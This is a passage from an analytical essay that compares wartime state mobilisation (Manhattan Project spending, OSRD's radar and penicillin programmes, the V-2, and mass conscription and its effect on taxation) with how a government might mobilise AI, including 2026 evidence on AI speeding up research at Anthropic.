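| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final enrichment of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
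| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other Oak Ridge plants |
| Centrifuge | Research and trials only | None, because the project dropped it in November 1942 |

Thermal diffusion separates uranium isotopes using the temperature difference between a hot wall and a cold wall. The government's uranium committee had rejected it in 1940, but the project returned to it in 1944 as a cheap way to give the other plants a better starting material.

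Hanford alone would have been enough for two of the three devices. The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion, more than half the total budget, and by August had produced material for one bomb. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants, in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing the neutrons in the reactors, but barely used what they made. Not all of the $1 billion was duplication, because the uranium plants ended up working in sequence, each one enriching material from the last.

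The strongest argument for parallel funding is that the Americans would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if they had followed the MAUD Committee's advice and relied on gaseous diffusion alone. The gaseous diffusion plant was the most expensive, and it only began producing uranium enriched to 23 per cent on 5 August 1945, the day before Hiroshima, according to a Wikipedia mirror. The electromagnetic plant's product averaged about 84 per cent.

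### AAA orders and Treasury silver

According to the Manhattan District's history, the project received a priority rating of AA-3 in July 1942, the ordinary rating for war construction. The higher AA-1 and AA-2 ratings were for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber. The highest rating obliged suppliers to fill a project's orders before anyone else's, but giving it to the whole project would have attracted attention. The project's general rating reached AA-1 only in July 1944, after other construction had also moved up.

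In September 1942 Groves obtained the authority to put AAA, the highest priority rating, on individual orders that would otherwise arrive too late. The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA order, which the project could not give without revealing secrets. So the board let the project's liaison officer in Washington issue the ratings himself and report each one within 24 hours. No other programme had this arrangement. Early in 1943, for instance, the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 per cent of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating. The project's order, rated AA-3, would have waited behind them, so the project upgraded it to AAA.

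James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project, later called the authority to use the AAA priority rating one of its turning points, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*. Yet AAA orders came to only about $77 million by March 1946, roughly 4 per cent of the project's cost. Between October 1944 and February 1945 the project placed 41 per cent of all AAA orders by value, and the rest of the Army placed 23 per cent. AAA orders could still be filled ahead of others because hardly anyone else was allowed to use the rating much.

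The project also used equipment that the war economy no longer needed. Almost all its construction machinery came from other government projects, and it obtained about 4,000 used machine tools along with 5,000 new ones. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed seventy tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The Washington office got all seventy from the Brewster factory on Long Island after hearing that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts there. It posted an officer at the factory to stop anyone else from removing the tools and kept army trucks ready to drive them west. A peacetime economy would not have had such a supply of idle military equipment nearby.

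Copper was harder to find. The electromagnetic plant's magnet coils needed thousands of tons of metal, and taking that much copper would have disrupted shell production. Silver conducts electricity better, and the Treasury had plenty in storage. The project first asked for about 6,000 tons and ended up borrowing 14,700. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted down the bars and cast them into magnet parts between October 1942 and September 1944. The Treasury got back all but 67 tons after the war, according to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*, the plant's own history. The plant kept the rest until 1970 to separate isotopes for medical research.

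The government used more direct compulsion to acquire land. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that the government took the main sites under wartime powers, displacing farmers and Native American communities, and that some residents had only 30 days to leave.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany had an early lead. Its chemists discovered fission, and by the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. But the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

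Nazi persecution had driven out many of the physicists who might have helped Germany build a bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations persuaded the MAUD Committee that a bomb was practical, were both refugees in Britain. The Germans were also short of heavy water, which they wanted to slow neutrons in a reactor. Their main source was a plant in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos damaged it in February 1943, and a year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany. The Americans used graphite to slow neutrons and had heavy water as a backup.

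Historians disagree about how much weight to give organisation, science and industry in explaining why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* emphasises the lack of central leadership and concludes that the Germans could have built a reactor. Gosling similarly thinks the government failed to form a coherent strategy. Wellerstein argues that German science was not very far behind, despite some mistakes, and that Germany failed because it did not turn the science into an industrial programme. He considers this much more important than the long-debated question of how well Werner Heisenberg, the best-known German physicist involved, understood chain reactions.

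Britain's experience supports Wellerstein. Britain had a sound design study in 1941, and its government took it seriously, but the country lacked the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to America. Better leadership might have given Germany a working reactor, but Germany would still have needed plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford to make a bomb.

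Germany would probably have had much more trouble finding enough copper, electricity and construction workers for an atomic bomb programme, and then protecting enormous plants from Allied bombers for two or three years, than finding the money. Its economy in 1944 was less than a third the size of America's, so a programme that cost as much as the Manhattan Project would have taken perhaps 1.4 per cent of its output. A government that was spending 70 per cent of output on the war could have found that. The United States had an ocean on either side and had the resources to build several kinds of plant without knowing which would work.

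### After the German threat had gone

For most of the war, Americans had little reliable information about the German programme. ALSOS, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe in 1944, found how little the Germans had achieved. By then the Manhattan Project had built most of its plants. It had spent $1.3 billion by the end of 1944, much more than stopping would have saved. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, it spent $69 million, more than in any other month that year. The spending figures come from an official history's monthly table, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce.

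The stated purpose had also changed. Two weeks before the German surrender, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. The first aim referred in practice to Japan, which nobody had feared would build a bomb first, and the second would still apply after the war.

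Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb, according to Holdren, in *Retrospective*. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. The Independent reports that he overheard an American general say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he still stayed for a while in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned in late 1944, when he learned that they had abandoned their effort long before. The authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth. He did not explain them publicly until he wrote *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat,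 1985).

Those who stayed on the project were not necessarily happy to continue. Many did not know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, so they could not have had Rotblat's doubts. Those who did know had other reasons to stay, including the continuing war with Japan. An arms race can therefore outlast the threat that began it, especially when secrecy keeps most people from noticing that the threat has gone.

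### How well the analogy with AI holds

A government effort to build AGI would have a much vaguer goal than the Manhattan Project had. Groves had to deliver a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and a single test could show whether it exploded. There is no comparable test for AGI. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that heavy spending works only once researchers have divided a problem into well-defined parts that many people can tackle at once. Spending even 40 per cent of American GDP on a bomb in 1932 would probably not have produced one by 1935, because nobody knew which plants to build. In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached that stage, though they said that adding more computing power to existing methods might be enough to produce AGI. Progress since then makes this more plausible, but researchers still disagree about what remains to be solved.

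The government's position as a buyer has changed even more. In 1942 it was the only customer for industrial quantities of uranium-235, and no company would have risked $2 billion to make it. Levin and Maas still assumed that private companies could not afford a Manhattan-sized AI project, which they put at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $80 billion a year. Five years later Berg and Ho put the same share at $122 billion, and found that even twice that amount was in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips. A government would therefore add less by spending money than by pooling equipment that rival companies already owned. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone could give the largest AI project four or five times as much computing power.

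Secrecy would be harder for an AI project. The Manhattan Project built isolated towns, censored research and divided the work so that few people saw the whole. AI companies sell their models to the public, publish some of their research and hire from one another. But basic nuclear physics was not secret in the 1940s either, and Wellerstein notes that the most closely guarded knowledge concerned chemistry, metallurgy and the construction of the plants. An AI project might try to protect its training methods and the finished model without hiding its existence or the general ideas behind it.

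The closest parallel is the physical bottleneck. Training a leading AI model requires large numbers of advanced chips and the electricity to run them, just as building a bomb required fissile material. Berg and Ho calculate that a national project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, by the end of 2027. These would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho expect chips to be a tighter limit than power, and warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply. The Manhattan Project had the advantage of building its most important plants in the United States.

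Chips also differ from uranium plants in having a large civilian market. Oak Ridge made nothing that ordinary businesses wanted, whereas a data centre can serve businesses one month and train a military model the next. A government could therefore start with existing equipment instead of waiting years for new plants, but this would take computing power away from civilians. The Treasury could lend its silver easily because the bars were sitting in vaults. Many of the AI chips a government might want would already be in use, some of them by companies that help to make its weapons.

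## Radar, penicillin and the V-2: how states directed wartime research

Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed American research on the atomic bomb until it handed the work to the Army in May 1943. It also directed research on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other military problems. All of this cost $536 million, less than a third of what the Manhattan Project spent, and OSRD never had more than about 1,500 staff. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reconstructs how OSRD worked, and warns that many surviving accounts come from people who helped run it and had their own views on postwar science policy.

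### How the research office worked

On 12 June 1940 Bush took Roosevelt a short proposal for a committee of scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and the committee of eight first met on 2 July. It decided to pay universities and companies to do the research instead of building its own laboratories. This was radical, because the federal government then funded almost no outside research except in agriculture. A year later Roosevelt expanded the committee into OSRD, which also covered medicine and the engineering needed to turn a laboratory device into something a factory could make.

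Ideas for weapons came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces or Allied governments. A specialist section turned each idea into a plan with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on the plans every week and Bush made the final decision, sometimes on the spot. His first condition for any project was that it help win the war. In medicine, laboratories sent in proposals and panels of leading researchers graded them.

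The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) chose contractors for speed and quality, and cared much less about cost or spreading the money fairly. Ten US states received about 90 per cent of the money. A contract stated the problem and the date of the final report but let the researchers choose their methods. It typically ran for around six months, and OSRD extended it if the work was going well. Officials could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

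Patents caused more trouble. At first the government reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They objected that they were lending their best researchers at cost, often for work close to the companies' own business, and that the government might then license the results to a competitor. After long negotiations OSRD let companies patent what they invented and took a free licence for military use. It kept the original terms in medicine and in the big university laboratories, where it had paid for much of the equipment and staff. Fission contracts began on the new terms, but OSRD switched them to the original terms when it became clear that the research might lead to a bomb.

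The committee originally expected the armed forces to develop and manufacture whatever it showed to be practicable. But soldiers who tested a new device without help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD eventually found manufacturers for trial batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets, and sent scientists to the front with the equipment.

### Radar

Radar detects objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Scientists understood the principle before the war, but they could not generate very short waves with enough power for most military uses. A British delegation removed this first obstacle in the autumn of 1940 by bringing the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves.

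The next bottleneck was people who knew how to use it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened its deliberately misnamed Radiation Laboratory on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists. They were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings by January, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. OSRD rejected a suggestion to divide the work among several universities because it thought this would be less efficient.

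Production was harder than the researchers had expected. They had thought they could simply give a manufacturer a working model, but few companies had experience with radar, those that did were busy with other war orders, and hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device and draw up plans, and the laboratory's researchers went to the factories where the sets were made.

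The armed forces then had to find operators and mechanics and work out what radar was useful for in battle, with help from scientists at the front and at military bases. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, well over the cost of the Manhattan Project, and $300 million worth of equipment for jamming enemy radar.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance, penicillin, that stopped bacteria growing. Ten years later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory in Oxford purified it, but they could not make enough to test it properly on people. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. A government agricultural laboratory began looking for ways to get more penicillin from the mould, while OSRD's medical committee persuaded four reluctant drug companies to work on production.

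The committee had little to offer the companies. Penicillin was already known, so nobody could patent it, and the companies paid for their own work. The committee did pass information between them, arrange protection from antitrust law and help them get equipment.

Penicillin output rose from 10 million units a month in 1941 to 40 million in 1942. One patient needed about a million units, so the 1942 output could treat around forty people a month. Doctors also needed evidence of what penicillin could treat, so the committee gave it free to hospitals that agreed to send back detailed case reports. It eventually received reports on more than 10,000 patients.

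The good results created a demand for penicillin that only large factories could meet. The War Production Board recruited 20 companies and supplied materials and technical advice, and another government agency helped pay for construction. Output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000 patients a month. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

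OSRD also paid for attempts to make penicillin chemically, without the mould. These failed during the war and may have slowed production from mould, because companies had reason to hesitate before building a plant that a synthetic drug might soon make worthless. The Manhattan Project could pursue several routes without this problem because the government paid for all the plants.

### The V-2

The German army's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. It first flew successfully in October 1942, and from September 1944 Germany fired more than 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The Allies could not shoot them down. But each carried a warhead of only about a ton, and all the warheads together weighed less than the bombs British aircraft dropped on Dortmund on one day in March 1945. The missiles could also miss by miles, so the army could not aim at anything much smaller than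 a city.

Michael Neufeld, a historian of the German rocket programme, puts its cost at about 2 billion marks, or half a billion wartime dollars. This is close to OSRD's entire budget, although the German figure includes factories and finished missiles and OSRD's does not. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assembled the missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen. Neufeld estimates that at least 10,000 of them died during V-2 production, about twice as many people as the missile killed.

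The V-2's engineers solved extremely difficult problems and got the missile into service before the war ended, but choosing to build it was a mistake. Bush faced a similar choice and put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. He was partly lucky, since the committee's leaders had been divided over whether fission had any military use. But he would have had good reason to prefer the bomb even if both weapons had been certain to work, because a weapon that destroys most of a city is still useful if it lands a mile off target, while a ton of explosive usually is not.

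Germany even had a cheaper alternative to the V-2 in the air force's V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried nearly as much explosive for a small fraction of the price. The V-1 was slow enough to shoot down, and the Allies did so partly with one of OSRD's most useful inventions, a fuze that used radio echoes to explode a shell near its target. The fuze was a much smaller project than a ballistic missile, but it made existing guns far more effective.

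The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) owed much of its success to how it chose projects. Its scientists worked closely with officers who had specific problems, such as finding submarines in the dark, and it could drop projects that were not helping. It still made some poor choices, such as trying to synthesise penicillin.

### Does war speed up innovation?

Penicillin is a strong example for people who think war speeds up research. Doctors waited more than a decade after Fleming's report for a usable drug, but factories were mass-producing it three years after Florey's trip to America. The war provided money, urgent demand and scientists willing to work on somebody else's problem.

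But most of the underlying science dated from before the war. James Conant, who helped Bush to run OSRD, thought that basic research should be done before a crisis. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's work had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. Nobody can say what they would have discovered if war work had not drawn them away from other research. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats this kind of disruption as one of four main trade-offs in crisis research.

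The search for a malaria drug also supports the sceptics' view. When Japan seized Java in 1942, it cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD supported research on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of these, chloroquine, became a very important drug after the war but came too late for the soldiers. They took atabrine, a German drug already on sale before the war, which they disliked for its side effects. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply.

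*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) provides the best evidence for lasting benefits. It uses records of all OSRD's contracts and the resulting patents. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share. This share is probably the nearest thing to a measure of how far the country mobilised its research, though it misses secret and unpatented work.

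To find the long-run effect, they divide the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. They calculate the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD had funded, and compare patenting before and after the war in clusters with higher and lower shares. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those without OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, patenting in electronics rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1960 was ten times its prewar level.

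Much of this growth came from new firms and firms that moved in. Direct follow-ups to wartime inventions do not explain it, and neither do later patents by the companies and inventors who had worked for OSRD. Federal money after the war helped, but the growth did not depend on it. Employment and the number of new firms also rose in related industries.

Some of the firms that moved in would presumably have invented things elsewhere, so losses in other counties may have offset part of the local gain. Gross and Sampat also find that American patenting in these technologies pulled sharply ahead of foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a real national gain. However, some of the gap could be due to the recent bombing or occupation of several other leading industrial countries. The evidence that the war shifted American invention towards electronics and communications is clearer than the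 evidence that it raised the total.

There is good evidence that war speeds up the step from a known principle to mass use, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up discovery.

### AI research in 2026

Scientists were scarcer than money at OSRD. AI that could do research would relieve such a shortage, and might let a state expand military research without stripping its civilian laboratories of scientists. The most detailed evidence on whether AI can do research comes from the companies that use it to build better AI.

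In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the role its Claude models play in its AI research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By the company's own account, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is either at this level or at the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

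Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI is doing, not how much faster the research is going.

OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

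One partly independent estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

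This is stronger evidence than the companies' own announcements, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks". Choosing which problem to work on, which is where the V-2 programme went wrong, is not a well specified task.

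Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher average estimate in informal polls and interviews, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. There are good reasons to doubt this number. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the framing was poor and that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

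If AI makes researchers better at improving AI, each new model could help produce the next one sooner. This feedback loop would keep accelerating only if models get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

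### What would become the limit

AI could make individual researchers twelve times as productive and still only double overall progress. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which is Amdahl's law. If half the work goes 12 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.85 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

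The closeness of 1.85 to METR's 1.9 is a coincidence, because I chose the half for illustration and the two estimates cover different periods.

Anthropic has met this problem, though. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A reader discussing a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa describes a similar limit, in which faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

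METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress at Anthropic. But the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this on trust.

Even if METR is right, its finding may not apply to weapons or medicine. AI researchers run their experiments on computers and can score the results on a benchmark almost immediately. Most wartime research also needs materials, prototypes and physical tests. The main physical limit on AI research is the supply of chips, so military and civilian research might compete for computing power instead of physicists.

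In the radar programme, AI could have done some of the work of the Radiation Laboratory's 4,000 staff, and perhaps drawn up production plans for the manufacturers. It would have helped less with the shortage of companies able to make the parts. It might have suggested better strains of penicillin mould or better growing conditions, but people would still have had to grow the mould, treat the patients and build the factories. The malaria programme would probably have gained more. If a model could have picked out the most promising few hundred of the 14,000 compounds, chloroquine might have reached the troops before the war ended.

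Governments can shorten testing, however. A government that expects to lose a war may accept risks it would refuse in peacetime, and OSRD's medical programme tested some treatments on prisoners and people in institutions. If AI produced many more candidate drugs and weapons than a country could test properly, pressure to shorten the tests would grow.

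## Mass armies: why states conscripted millions and then stopped

Wartime research needed a few thousand good scientists, but the armed forces needed millions of people, most without special skills. Before the nineteenth century no state could keep an army of millions in the field, and since the 1970s the richest states have largely stopped wanting one. Several writers argue that governments gave ordinary people votes, welfare and a fairer tax system partly in return for mass military service. If they are right, an army of machines could weaken the political position of the people it replaces.

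### Two centuries of the participation ratio

In August 1793 revolutionary France faced invasion and declared a *levée en masse*, which called up unmarried men from 18 to 25 and told everyone else to support them. Many scholars date the mass army from this decree, but figures in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) make it look less important. The French army reached 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747. Because the population had also grown, the share of it in the military rose by only about 60 per cent, to 2.7 per cent, and by 1797 that share had fallen to 1.4 per cent.

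Napoleon dropped the levée and went back to an older kind of conscription, in which a rich man could pay someone to serve in his place. His army of 800,000 in 1812 again took 2.7 per cent of the population. The French forces of 1918 were 6.6 times as large and took about 16 per cent.

The table gives averages for the great powers in years when they were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average participation ratio | Highest ratio |
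|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

Sweden's army was equal to 19 per cent of its population in 1632, but it relied heavily on foreign troops. The next highest figure for that century is 5.6 per cent. Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth century and the nineteenth, but the share of the population serving in them hardly changed. That share doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars.

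Britain ended conscription in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France around 2000. The United States now has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4 per cent of its population, down from 9 per cent in 1945. Much of that fall came from the end of the Second World War, but the country later fought for years in Iraq and Afghanistan without a draft.

### Railways and guided missiles

Before the railway, armies fed themselves largely by taking food from the land they crossed, which limited how many men could stay in one place. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stopped. Railways removed this limit by carrying food to the troops, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces. France was the first country to make serious military use of railways, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

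Later technology had the opposite effect. Radar, lasers, satellites and guided missiles let an army hit a target from far away, so it needs fewer soldiers near the target. They also make a large concentration of troops easy to hit. Soviet planners were among the first to worry about this. Their plan for a war in Europe depended on pushing a mass army quickly westwards, and from the late 1970s they feared that American precision weapons would stop it.

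On this account, states fielded mass armies only in the period when they could supply millions of soldiers and still needed them at the front. Universal conscription mostly arrived in the same period. Onorato and colleagues count conscription as universal if it does not exempt property owners or let people buy a replacement. Austria adopted it in 1868, Russia in 1874, and France in 1905, after a brief experiment in 1793. Prussia adopted it much earlier, in 1813, although many better-off men there still avoided service.

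### What the data show

The study covers 13 great powers in 443 country-years of war between 1600 and 2000. The first test looks for shifts in mobilisation at three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution, 1859, and 1970, roughly when effective cruise missiles became available. It estimates

M = c + a·D1789 + b·D1859 + d·D1970

where M is either the size of a country's forces or its participation ratio, and c is a constant for each country. Each D is 0 before its date and 1 from then on, so b measures how much higher mobilisation was after 1859 than between 1789 and 1859.

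They found no clear change after 1789. After 1859, armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the participation ratio was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, armies shrank by about 1.2 million and the ratio fell by 2 points, almost cancelling its earlier rise.

Many other things changed around those dates, so the second test adds the length of each country's railway track and whether it had cruise missiles. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. With these variables included, the estimated shift in army size after 1859 falls from 2 million to about 219,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

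Railways seem to explain the size of armies better than they explain the share of the population in them, known as the participation ratio. The shift in that ratio after 1859 falls only from 2.1 points to 1.2 and remains statistically significant. Improvements in food preservation and disease prevention might account for some of the rest, but the study had no direct measure of either.

States that wanted big armies might also have built more railways, so the track could partly be a result of that aim rather than a cause of larger armies. The evidence suggests this is not a serious problem. Governments that expected war tended to nationalise their railways, but they then built less new track than countries with private lines. The British navy provides another check, because ships do not depend on railways for supplies. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent, while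 the army grew by 1,231 per cent.

The case for missiles is much weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and none on the scale of the world wars. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the study leaves out both world wars. The results are also similar when nuclear weapons replace cruise missiles in the analysis, so the data cannot show whether states stopped raising mass armies because precise weapons made soldiers less useful or because nuclear weapons made general war too dangerous.

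### Nationalism, democracy and population

The main rival explanation is nationalism. Governments had to persuade millions of people to fight, and supporters of this view think the French Revolution showed them how. The study uses literacy as a proxy for nationalism, on the theory that states taught national loyalty in schools. Literacy had no clear effect on its own, but it was associated with larger armies where the railway network was dense. Nationalism may therefore have helped states fill armies that only railways could supply, which seems plausible, though literacy is a crude measure of national loyalty.

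Democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their populations than other states, after adjusting for other factors. According to HistoryNet, armies also had more young men to recruit from the eighteenth century, because more boys survived to adulthood in good health and changes in farming reduced the demand for their labour.

### What people got in return

Harold James, a historian at Princeton, argues in Project Syndicate that both world wars widened the right to vote because governments had to reward soldiers and their families. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. But not every state expanded the vote in exchange for service. Germany had let all men over 25 vote for its national parliament since 1871. The Soviet Union put more than 12 million people in uniform without giving them free elections, which suggests that a sufficiently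 coercive state can get mass service without offering much political power in return.

Economists have made a similar argument about public services and national identity. In an abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites began to provide public goods so that people would accept conscription. Sometimes the benefits came before the war. In *From Welfare to Warfare*, Voth and Caprettini found that Americans in areas with more generous welfare spending in the 1930s bought more war bonds and volunteered in greater numbers in the Second World War.

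The best evidence for an exchange comes from taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage compared top income tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. War with mass mobilisation was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. Extending the vote to all men had no such effect. They argue that voters support high taxes on the rich when the state has treated people unequally in some other way, as it did when it conscripted the young and let the wealthy stay at home and profit. Canada is their clearest example. In April 1917 its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, opponents demanded the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax in July.

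Taxes rose for everyone in wartime, but they rose most for the rich. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce these estimates of total tax as a share of income in Britain:

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

In a study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, Stasavage and Scheve again found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised tax rates, and little that wider suffrage did. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes Juliana Londoño Vélez, who reached a similar conclusion about wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served.

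### Doubts about the exchange

In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, Hemel accepts that mobilisation raised top tax rates but is not convinced by their explanation. If young men are risking their lives, fairness seems to require more from everyone at home, not just from the rich. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because the top American rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War and then fell to 70 per cent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

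Hemel suggests that bargaining power may have mattered more than arguments about fairness in raising wartime taxes. Mass armies made ordinary people's bodies unusually valuable, so they could demand more in return for fighting. If fairness drove the taxes, voters might support high taxes on AI companies that profit from a war, even if few people have to fight in it. But if bargaining power drove them, ordinary people would lose that power as soon as machines could take their place.

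*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) supports the bargaining view. It found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert, 2019) found much smaller increases in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments there wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding. An AI war that wrecked data centres and factories could create the same pressure to keep those taxes low.

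Thin evidence suggests that military service produced concessions mainly where people could also vote. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two models, mobilisation raised top tax rates by only about 1 percentage point in countries without competitive elections and by 24 points in countries with them. The other model shows a smaller difference that is not statistically significant.

Mass service did not always strengthen democracy either. *Loose Cannons*, a study of Weimar Germany, found that an extra percentage point of veterans in a constituency's population raised the vote share of anti-democratic right-wing parties by about 1.2 percentage points. Some of those parties later helped Hitler take power.

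### If the state no longer needs its people

AI could continue the change that missiles began. The economist Noah Smith argues in *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion) that infantry dominated for centuries because a person with a gun is cheap and easy to train. Autonomous drones would end that dominance if they became cheaper than infantry at any scale.

James expects this to move power away from ordinary people. He compares them with the medieval aristocracy, which owed its political claims to fighting and lost its legitimacy after it stopped. The comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because institutions can protect a group long after its original source of power has gone. The British House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911, centuries after knights had stopped winning battles.

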